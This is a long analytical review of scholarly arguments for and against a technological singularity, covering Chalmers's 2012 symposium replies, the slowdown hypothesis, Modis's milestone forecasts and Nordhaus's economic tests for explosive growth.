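Chalmers and the physicist Uziel Awret agreed on the project at the closing party of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret (2012) explains in *Introduction* that the journal solicited commentaries and also accepted submissions, and received enough to fill two special issues. The 28 authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. The rest came from fields such as physics, neuroscience, economics and psychology, and a few came from outside universities.

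Chalmers later replied to them all and sorted them by attitude. He found about four wholehearted supporters, eleven who leaned towards a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three mild sceptics and seven wholehearted sceptics. He left out one philosopher, Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. So the supporters and sympathisers outnumbered the sceptics by three to two. This is weak evidence of opinion among academics in general, because people who agree to write about a singularity are more likely to find the idea interesting.

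Eight commentaries, by the seven wholehearted sceptics and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, disputed a premise of the argument or predicted a defeater. Dennett mostly declined to discuss the argument. Four others discussed whether a singularity would happen, from a more favourable starting point. The remaining thirteen developed other themes, such as whether a person would survive uploading, how to keep a dangerous AI confined, and what theologians had said about superhuman minds long before computers existed.

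Some of these thirteen were careful but did not criticize the hypothesis. For example, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would stop anyone from building a better one until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist before the nanny was ready. Both assumed that superhuman AI was possible.

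### Can people build a human-level machine?

Most of the sceptics attacked the first premise. Greenfield argued that the brain doesn't work by computation and that its neurons constantly adapt, so nobody can treat them as fixed components and swap in artificial ones. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen argued that a brain can't be separated from its body and surroundings. According to Chalmers, they and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn feared that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence: understanding for Greenfield, embodiment for Heylighen and culture for Nunn.

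Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with processing information. If intelligence requires understanding, the question becomes whether people can build machines that understand. If it requires a body and a culture, engineers can give a machine a robotic body and the company of other machines, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This reply is effective against the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but less so against the claim that it is very hard, because each addition gives engineers more to build.

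The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time available. In response, Chalmers relied on his long deadline. He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and "threw in" a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these estimates were not science.

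Allowing three centuries makes the premise hard to refute, but it also means that Chalmers was defending a much weaker claim than the one Kurzweil had made to the public. If Plotnitsky is right that nobody will emulate a brain in the next hundred years, that would refute any forecast based on uploading by the 2040s, but not Chalmers's argument.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander claimed that nobody could design a mind better than the human one without completely understanding human psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a completely different route to such a mind. Engineers have since built very capable neural networks without anything like a complete theory of the mind, which supports Chalmers's reply.

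Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, tried to refute the argument with the theory of computation, which holds that no ordinary computer, however fast, can solve certain problems. Bringsjord argued that human minds can solve some of these problems and so belong to a higher class, and that a machine in the lower class can never create one in the higher. He concluded that AI can't reach the human level and that ordinary AI can't produce AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the lower class, which would leave plenty of room there for machines far more intelligent than people. And if human brains do use some natural process that no computer can imitate, engineers could try to build the same process into a machine. Bringsjord's conclusion doesn't follow unless he can show that humans are near the top of the lower class or that only biology can use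 such a process.

The most successful objection to this part of the argument came from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, who were both sympathetic to it. They examined the claim that people can produce intelligence because evolution did. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet will still see that evolution produced them, so they can learn very little from their own existence about how easy that was. They can't infer that artificial evolution would produce intelligence in a reasonable time. Shulman and Bostrom tried to defend the evolutionary argument with evidence that doesn't have this flaw, such as the separate evolution of considerable intelligence in octopuses. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to this defense, but in the clearest concession of his reply, he concluded that the evolutionary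 argument should have only a secondary role, with brain emulation as the main support.

### Must each improvement lead to another?

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disputed the second and third premises. He argued that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit if each is much smaller than the one before. He added that no method of improvement can be extended indefinitely.

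Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every step is at least as large as some fixed amount, which means the steps can't add up to a limit. He also replied that the extendible method only has to work once, to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to come up with new methods.

The first answer is correct but leaves most of the problem open. Even if the steps are defined as equal in size, McDermott can still doubt that machines could keep taking them. Chalmers acknowledged this, and said that whether they could depends on the proportionality thesis. The second answer is better, because McDermott had assumed that the whole explosion requires an extendible method, when only the first stage does.

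McDermott also had a more technical version of his argument, which assumed that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). On that assumption, no method is extendible if "extendible" means that each new program can efficiently solve every problem of a certain hard type, up to ever larger sizes. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied in a book chapter that year that an intelligence explosion doesn't require extendibility in this sense, because a machine only has to become far better than people, who can't solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed.

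Chalmers then argued that even if machines soon hit a limit on intelligence, greater speed and numbers would produce something close to a singularity. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to match even one of those geniuses, the being would have to think 158 million times faster than a human. But the project also had to build enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and no amount of fast thinking would have finished them in a second. The example also shifts from intelligence to speed, and Chalmers had stipulated in 2010 that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

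A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley offered a better test of Good's reasoning by imagining a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, although the wording is almost the same as Good's. Chalmers took the parody seriously and suggested two flaws. People may not be able to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. Supporters of Good's argument can reply that pupils have human brains with fixed limits, while engineers can redesign a machine. That may well be right, but Good's argument doesn't establish it, so it needs separate evidence.

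Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture had been developing too, so he argued that intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. Chalmers replied that three points a decade gives only 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ but far short of a mind that surpasses humans as much as humans surpass mice. Chalmers was right that the time limit matters, but a Singularity that takes centuries is much closer to Hanson's picture of gradual growth than to the sudden takeoff the two sides had debated in 2008.

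Chalmers found it "a mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it. This isn't quite fair to Aleksander, who, by Awret's account, argued that designing a machine that can design machines as well as people do is much harder than Chalmers imagined, and that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. That is a direct denial of the thesis, but Chalmers replied only to Aleksander's other arguments. Still, neither Aleksander nor McDermott seems to have offered measurements of how returns diminish, and Chalmers had no measurements showing that they don't.

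### Is there one thing that could explode?

Several critics, including Prinz and Nunn according to Thorstad, doubted that intelligence is a single quantity. Ned Block, a New York University philosopher who did not write for the symposium, raised the same doubt in a separate discussion with Chalmers. According to *The Singularity, Again*, a post on the Brains Blog, he suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. If people are intelligent because they have hundreds of unrelated skills, improving one skill may not improve the others.

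Chalmers had prepared for this objection in 2010 by restating his argument in terms of two abilities, G and H, without the word "intelligence". G must be self-amplifying, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. H is an ability people care about, and it must rise at least slightly when G rises enough. For instance, G could be skill at programming and H the ability to reason about scientific problems. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, an explosion in G will occur and cause one in H.

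This is a good answer to Block, because a bag of tricks can still explode if one of the tricks is making better tricks. But it makes clearer that the argument also requires other abilities to rise with programming skill. Programming skill might explode without improving political judgement or the ability to cure diseases, and Chalmers agreed that how far abilities rise together is an open question. Researchers have found that different mental abilities go together in people, but that is weak evidence about machines, since a chess program can play very well and do nothing else.

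Dennett had a related worry that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter. His reply seems sufficient, since Dennett didn't say which premise the distortion would make false.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, was one of the four wholehearted supporters and said he agreed with essentially everything Chalmers had written, but he also asked the hardest questions about what would increase in an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If engineers speed up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants will notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside will soon find the activity too fast to follow, and may not even recognise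 it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. So computing speed could explode without anybody, inside or outside, experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible if the virtual world has a fixed amount of computing power, even if its inhabitants improve their algorithms. This contradicts the idea of a software-only explosion and is striking from a supporter, but he gave hardly any argument for it.

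His most original objection was that intelligence may have a maximum. With Shane Legg he had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1 by averaging its performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No real computer can run it, but machines could come closer and closer to it. On this definition intelligence can't grow without limit, so at first sight an explosion seems impossible.

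Games show what Hutter means. In noughts and crosses there is a perfect strategy, anyone can learn it, and a superintelligence would play no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an unimaginable amount of computation, so players can keep improving for a very long time. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily with time t, so that I = t, and perfect play is I = 1. Nothing explodes. But somebody could choose to measure the same program by

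1 / (1 − I).

The new measure is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The program is the same on either measure, so the "singularity" comes entirely from the choice of scale.

Chalmers recognized a version of this problem in 2010, when he wrote that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He asked readers to use measures that fit their intuitions. As Hutter's example shows, this leaves a lot open, because nobody can check whether a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent designs another that is 10 percent better again until someone defines what 10 percent means. Critics and supporters would do better to argue about something they can measure, such as how quickly a machine solves research problems.

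Hutter still did not reject the hypothesis. He saw no good reason to think that humans are near the maximum, and observed that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. Even a tiny advantage near the top of the scale might decide which of two machines wins a conflict. Chalmers added that an explosion would probably have effects that outsiders could see, and that a real speed-up would not be perfectly uniform, so insiders would have slower processes to compare themselves with. Both replies are reasonable and suggest that people would notice the event, but they don't solve the problem of measuring it.

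Prinz's other objection used Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. If singularities are likely, Prinz reasoned, there have probably been some already, and superintelligent beings have created far more simulated minds than there are natural ones. So we are probably simulated, and our creators will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that scientists usually run simulations in bulk and look only at the statistics afterwards. Superintelligent scientists might do the same, and so never notice us or have a reason to intervene. He added that if Prinz was right about the danger, it would be a defeater, which his argument allows for, so the premises would still be true. It is hard to imagine any evidence that could settle the disagreement.

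### Dennett declines the argument

Dennett was probably the best-known sceptic in the symposium, and his commentary was the least concerned with the Singularity. In a passage that a reader quoted in the Less Wrong discussion *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, he called thinking about the Singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it distracts people from a much more serious threat that has already arrived, their dependence on the internet. The rest of his paper offers seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers believes that physical processes can't fully explain consciousness.

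McDermott made a similar complaint, that environmental collapse and nuclear war were more urgent subjects. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He thought that if there were even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

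Dennett's complaint was about how philosophers should spend their time. He may have been right about the internet, but his complaint would apply equally if a singularity were certain to happen in 2200. Apart from the remark about human-centred measures, he gave no reason to think any premise was false. Chalmers ended that part of his reply by wishing Dennett would bring his usual seriousness to the Singularity. Yudkowsky and other supporters had long complained that eminent people rejected the idea without arguing against it, and Dennett did so after reading a 59-page article on the subject and accepting an invitation to respond.

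It would be wrong to treat Dennett's commentary as typical, though, because Chalmers found that the other two mild sceptics and three of the seven wholehearted ones had dealt with his arguments, the last three in detail. Dennett later discussed the subject with Chalmers in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, on the website Edge, where Chalmers argued that the hundred billion or so human minds that have ever existed occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

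### Tipler and the journal's standards

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, claimed to prove from physics that a singularity is inevitable. In Chalmers's summary, Tipler argues that if the universe expands forever, black holes will evaporate, which would contradict quantum mechanics, so the universe must eventually collapse. The collapse would break the second law of thermodynamics unless intelligent beings guided it in a very particular way. Carbon-based life could not survive the heat, so Tipler concludes that there must be artificial intelligence.

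Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to judge the physics but expected most physicists to question several steps, including the claim that the universe must collapse. He also found two gaps in Tipler's argument that don't depend on the physics. Intelligent beings that aren't made of carbon need not be artificial, and Tipler hadn't ruled out that machines no smarter than people could guide the collapse. A third, equally serious gap is that proving machines must exist near the end of the universe doesn't show whether they will exist within centuries.

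Supporters on Less Wrong were embarrassed. One thought that if a paper like Tipler's could survive peer review, readers would think even less of work that had never been through it. Another explained that journals often don't review special issues strictly, because the editors have solicited the papers and correct them only lightly, but he didn't know whether this journal had done so. In another sign of loose editing, Muehlhauser and Salamon noted that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a misunderstanding with the editors.

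Publication in the symposium is not much evidence of a paper's quality, whether it came from a supporter or a critic. The weakest paper may well have been a supporter's. But Chalmers answered nearly everyone in public, so readers can compare the objections with his replies, which strict review doesn't provide.

In his commentary, Jürgen Schmidhuber told philosophers to stop discussing the Singularity in the abstract because AI researchers were close to achieving it. He pointed to his own "Gödel machines", programs designed to rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that the change is an improvement. Chalmers was sceptical, since nobody had come close to building a useful one. Schmidhuber also reported that his group's neural networks, running on cheap chips made for video games, had begun to win competitions in recognising handwriting and traffic signs. Most later progress in AI depended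 on this technology, but it received less attention in the debate than Gödel machines did.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses* in the same year. Its editors, Eden and colleagues, thought the idea had to become a coherent and falsifiable conjecture before scientists could accept it, so they sent contributors fifteen questions. Critics had been asking some of these for years: what the hypothesis is, whether evidence could refute it, what is supposed to be accelerating, and under what conditions an intelligence explosion would occur. The editors admitted that supporters disagreed about so many basic points that the idea's coherence was doubtful.

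Nineteen chapters follow the introduction, and the last six are in a part called "Skepticism". These include the AAAI panel's report, Theodore Modis's argument that growth curves level off, and two chapters, by Diane Proudfoot and by Bringsjord and colleagues, that compare belief in the Singularity to religious faith.

Seventeen of the nineteen chapters are followed by at least one short reply, usually by someone with a different view. Hanson answered two chapters by people who took an intelligence explosion seriously. In the other direction, Vinge answered three of the sceptical chapters, Kurzweil answered Modis, and Yudkowsky answered a chapter on slowing progress. Anissimov, who had quarrelled with the Futurisms writers in 2009, replied to Bringsjord. Each exchange stops there, because the chapter authors did not get to respond to the replies. Still, the book shows that the best-known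 supporters had scholarly critics and were willing to answer them.

### The slowdown hypothesis

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, wrote the chapter that Yudkowsky answered. They believed human-like AI was possible and found none of the philosophical objections to it compelling. But they thought research on the mind tends to slow down as it succeeds, because each discovery reveals further abilities that nobody had known were needed.

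They expressed this as a formula. Let b be a machine's performance on one mental process, from 0 for hopeless to 1 for fully intelligent. The machine's distance from intelligence is the sum of its shortfalls over every process that researchers are studying:

D = Σ (1 − b).

If researchers know of one process and their machine scores 0.8 on it, D is 0.2 and the goal seems close. If they then discover that intelligence also requires two other processes, on which the machine scores 0, D jumps to 2.2. Plebe and Perconti assumed that performance on each process keeps improving but that new processes keep appearing, about every five years in one calculation and every eight in another. D rose over a century in both calculations. They also tried a milder assumption, that later discoveries matter less and come less often. D then stayed around 1 for the whole century and never approached 0.

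Plebe and Perconti's main evidence was research on vision. In 1959 neuroscientists found brain cells that respond to lines at particular angles. This looked like a big step towards machines that see, but it turned out to be a small part of what was needed. They drew a diagram of thirteen separate processes that researchers had since tried to simulate, including colour, motion, attention and face recognition. They made a similar point about language, arguing that nothing comparable had followed in the twenty years after a small neural network learned some grammar in 1990.

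The formula has a flaw that Plebe and Perconti partly acknowledge. In the example above, D rises from 0.2 to 2.2 because the researchers' list has changed, not because the machine has got worse. They also wrote down a version that counts every process intelligence requires, including those nobody has begun to study. In that version a new discovery adds nothing to D, because the process was already on the list with a shortfall of 1, so D can only fall. They set this version aside because nobody knows the complete list. That is a fair reason for not calculating with it, but it means that their rising curves show only the apparent distance to the goal. The argument explains well why forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic for so long, but it is a poor reason to think that progress itself must slow.

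In a reply of less than two pages, Yudkowsky objected instead that the model doesn't fit the past. If returns to intelligence diminished sharply, evolution should have taken far longer to get from early hominids to humans than from the first brains to early hominids, but it took far less. Human brains are about four times the size of those hominids' brains, yet what humans have achieved is out of all proportion to that difference. He also complained that the model leaves out the feedback loop in which machines take over the research. He wrote that nobody had ever made a realistic model that fits both evolution and the history of technology and doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

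Yudkowsky's point about evolution counts against diminishing returns to bigger brains, but Plebe and Perconti were writing about diminishing returns to research, and natural selection improved vision without having to understand it. His point about the feedback loop is stronger, because the question is whether returns to research would keep diminishing once machines did the work. Plebe and Perconti discussed this in a section on machines that design machines, but answered only that no artificial system had ever designed a new algorithm.

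This was a reasonable thing to say in 2012, but it is no longer true. In 2022, for example, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. Plebe and Perconti's view of language has also held up poorly. They expected progress to come from simulating the brain's processes one by one, and dismissed systems such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson partly because they didn't work like a brain. Large language models don't follow the brain's division of labour either, yet they learned grammar, translation and much else from a single kind of training. Plebe and Perconti had identified a real pattern in one way of doing research, but engineers later found another way.

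### The claim of neglect after 2012

In a 2016 report for policymakers, Eden tried to separate the arguments with merit from the fallacies and misunderstandings on both sides. Eden also addressed whether the debate was legitimate at all, which people were evidently still disputing. In 2018 the journal *Information* ran a special issue called "AI and the Singularity: A Fallacy or a Great Opportunity?", edited by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan, both critics of the idea. In one of its papers, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined six objections by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Yampolskiy agreed with much of what Walsh said, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

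After 2012, it was no longer true that academics had ignored the hypothesis. Philosophers, AI researchers and cognitive scientists had published objections to specific premises, and supporters had answered them in the same journal or book. One could still reasonably complain that much of this exchange happened by invitation, and that the invited critics had focused more on whether human-level AI is possible than on what would happen after it was built. Chalmers had told them that his argument was most likely to fail at the proportionality thesis. In 2024, Thorstad published the first long philosophical attack on that thesis that Chalmers could not easily have answered with a definition.

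## What did forecasters and economists find when they tested the growth claims?

Chalmers and his commentators had no measurements to settle whether intelligence would keep growing. Other critics had data, but on other quantities, such as the spacing of historical breakthroughs and the output of the American economy. These data matter most for Kurzweil's forecast, which was based on trends, and for an economic version of the Singularity in which growth rates climb far above any in the past. They matter less for Good's argument, because nobody has records of a machine that redesigns itself.

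### One set of milestones, two futures

In a 2002 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, combined more than a dozen lists of turning points in the history of the universe. The lists contained 302 events in total and included Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and one from Paul Boyer, a Nobel-winning biochemist. Modis plotted the dates, found that they formed clusters, and treated each cluster as one milestone. This gave him 28 milestones. The first was the Big Bang, and the last, dated to 1995, combined the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil charted the milestones early in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change is accelerating.

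Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, his chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

change = importance / years until the next milestone.

In his units, importance is about 1. The industrial revolution came 123 years before the next milestone, so it scores 1/123, or about 0.008. That next milestone, a cluster that includes electricity and modern physics, came 50 years before nuclear energy and the transistor, so it scores 1/50, or 0.02.

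Modis then fitted two curves to these scores. One was an exponential, on which each milestone brings about twice as much change as the one before. The other was a bell curve, shaped like the growth rate of an S-curve, and peaked in the mid-1990s. The bell curve fitted the past a little better, but Modis called this a weak argument and relied more on the forecasts. The bell curve put the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential put them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. If the bell curve is right, people born in the 1940s will see more change than anyone before or after.

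This method is weak because its scores are just the inverse of waiting times. Modis had no separate measure of how much the printing press or the internet changed the world, so the results depend entirely on which events make the list and on the assumption that they matter equally. He acknowledged that one list consisted of his own guesses, that another came without dates and he supplied them, and that a third was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

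Modis himself also raised the most damaging objection: people remember more of the recent past than of the distant past, and he thought this alone could explain why milestones seem to come ever faster. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He later wrote that he got this passage into the book over the editor's vehement objections. If memory does explain the pattern, Kurzweil loses some of his evidence for acceleration and Modis loses his own evidence for a peak.

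Modis later answered in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that nobody forgets the greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent ones, starting with the Renaissance. That makes forgetting less of a worry, but it also means that a curve with three adjustable numbers depends mainly on six points.

### Did the milestones arrive on time?

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024; first available in 2022), Modis pointed out that the exponential he fitted had predicted five new milestones in twenty years and that he had seen none. This counts against his exponential, but not directly against Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in the 2040s. Modis had acknowledged in 2012 that his exponential brought the Singularity forward by about twenty years.

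In 2025 Modis decided that AI was a milestone comparable to the internet and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. The previous gap between milestones had been 45 years. The bell curve had predicted that the next gap would be 38 years, and the exponential curve had predicted 14. By Modis's dating it was 28 years, which was closer to the bell curve's prediction but still shorter.

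Modis refitted the curve using only human history since the domestication of fire, with 128 events grouped into 14 milestones. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events, which he checked and edited. The new curve again puts the peak at about the present. It puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, whereas the old curve had put the corresponding milestone, the second after the internet, in 2078. Modis found the similarity between the two curves encouraging. But the method does not narrow down the future very much if it can accommodate a ten-year error and move the following date by more than 25 years. Another milestone of the same size in the 2030s would show more clearly that the method had failed, provided that someone other than Modis decided whether it qualified.

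### Why early data fit both curves

Modis also made a more general argument, that "natural growth" always follows S-curves and never stays exponential. The trouble is that the two look alike for a long time. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit. Another starts at almost the same level and pace but has a ceiling of 1,000, so that after t years it equals

2ᵗ / (1 + 2ᵗ/1000).

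| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Excess of the first over the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 6.4% |
| 7 | 128 | 113.5 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 505.9 | 102% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891.2 | 819% |

If measurements are accurate to within 10 percent, nobody can reliably distinguish an exponential from a curve with a ceiling of a thousand during the first six years. In practice it takes longer, because a forecaster can fit an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate to the same data. With a ceiling of a million, the gap is only 0.1 percent after ten years and doesn't reach 13 percent until year 17. The first six years of data therefore fit a ceiling of a thousand, a ceiling of a million and no ceiling at all. They don't justify extending an exponential indefinitely or claiming to know that the ceiling is close.

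Modis calculated that an exponential curve and an S-curve differ by 15 percent when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and argued that a trend with serious effects on society must already be about that far along. If so, only a seven- to fourteenfold increase remains, which is far too little for a Singularity. But a trend can have large effects while it is still a tiny fraction of its ceiling, and his examples don't rule this out, because he chose the ceiling in each one before locating the turning point. That choice makes a large difference in his own population figures. An S-curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 flattens out this century, while one fitted to the years 0 to 2000 approaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700.

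American oil shows the difficulty even better. Modis found that from 1859 to 1951 an exponential fitted total production about as well as an S-curve, and that only later data favoured the S-curve. His curve implies that annual production should rise to a single peak and then decline for good. Production did decline after 1970, but fracking carried it past the old peak in 2018. This fits Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves. Modis replied that cascades themselves form larger S-curves, as when chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries. His reply is reasonable, but it gives no way to estimate how high the larger curve for computing goes.

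His other dated forecasts had mixed results. He fitted a curve to AIDS deaths up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off in the 1990s at just over 2 percent of all American deaths, when others feared catastrophe. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop growing for a while at 33 percent of the population, but by 2023 two-thirds of the world's people were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. S-curves are a useful reminder that trends end, but Modis's have not reliably predicted when.

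### Does growing complexity slow research?

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*, giving a reason to expect a slowdown. They named both Vinge and Kurzweil but mainly disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. In passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they accept that such a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time.

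AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves' argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, but Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of a "complexity brake". They argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance in understanding makes the remaining task look bigger. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, contrasts the complexity brake with Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

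Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, because the article borrowed the book's title but cited only a 2001 essay. He also repeated the genome argument that Horgan had attacked in 2010. He said the genome is so small that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, and an engineer needs to understand only those patterns.

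Kurzweil had a better example of software progress than he had given Holland or Lanier. A report by the American president's science advisers described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, some 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This example refutes any general claim that software doesn't improve exponentially. But Allen and Greaves were worried about software that nobody knew how to specify, whereas a planning problem has a precise statement and a correct answer.

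Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied as a transhumanist that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This is only partly true, since anyone who copies a brain has to know which details matter. Building AI from scratch has so far worked better than copying brains, since today's neural networks didn't need a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, and it still makes uploading by the 2040s less likely, but it did not hold back AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

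### Nordhaus's condition for explosive growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017), a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, tested whether rapid progress in computing, which makes it cheaper, would cause explosive growth across the whole economy. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a Singularity. Although he quoted Good and cited Kurzweil, he did not examine whether machines would become superintelligent. The paper revised one he had circulated in 2015, and he published the final version in 2021.

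By his figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. This need not matter much to the economy, because people also need goods such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1 percent fall in the cost of capital relative to labour leads firms to use 1.25 percent more capital relative to labour, so spending on capital rises as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, spending on capital falls as it gets cheaper.

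In a standard model with an elasticity of σ, multiplying the effective amount of capital per worker by m multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by

m^((σ−1)/σ).

Nordhaus's condition for a Singularity is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) stays above 1. Suppose capital earns a third of national income, and effective capital then grows 1,000-fold relative to labour. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 67 percent. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 8 percent, and further improvements in computers hardly affect growth because labour has become the bottleneck.

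When it does, capital's share approaches 100 percent and output Y becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = c·A·K. Here K is the stock of capital, A is its productivity and c is a constant. If A grows at a rate h and people invest a fraction s of output, then, leaving out depreciation,

growth rate of Y = h + s·c·A.

Since A grows exponentially, so does the second term, which doubles about every seven years when h is 10 percent. The growth rate rises without limit, but output never reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a fixed workforce, h at 10 percent and σ at 1.25, and growth became extremely high after about 70 years. In year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, even though workers received a vanishing share of income.

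In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson noted that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model although the rate of innovation never changes. So the model leaves out Good's loop, and whether an economy passes or fails Nordhaus's tests may not show whether that loop works.

### The tests and their results

Nordhaus looked at consumers first. If they spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, the economy will shift towards its most dynamic industries. He compared changes in price and spending for 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on information technology did rise as its prices fell, but its six categories showed no consistent pattern. Even a favourable result would only have raised growth towards the rate of the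 fastest-growing industries. Unlimited growth has to come from production, for which he had six tests.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data put it close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
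| Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising information share of the capital stock | Up, mainly in intellectual property, though the share of computers has recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Negative |

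For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how long the trend would have to continue. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached 80 percent. That share was about 40 percent in 2015 and rising by 0.47 points a year, so it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80 percent. Nordhaus summarized the two estimates as 100 years or more and concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

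The strongest evidence here against the growth claims is that productivity growth fell between the 1950s and 2014. It should have risen if technology as a whole were already speeding up the economy, as Kurzweil's theory suggests.

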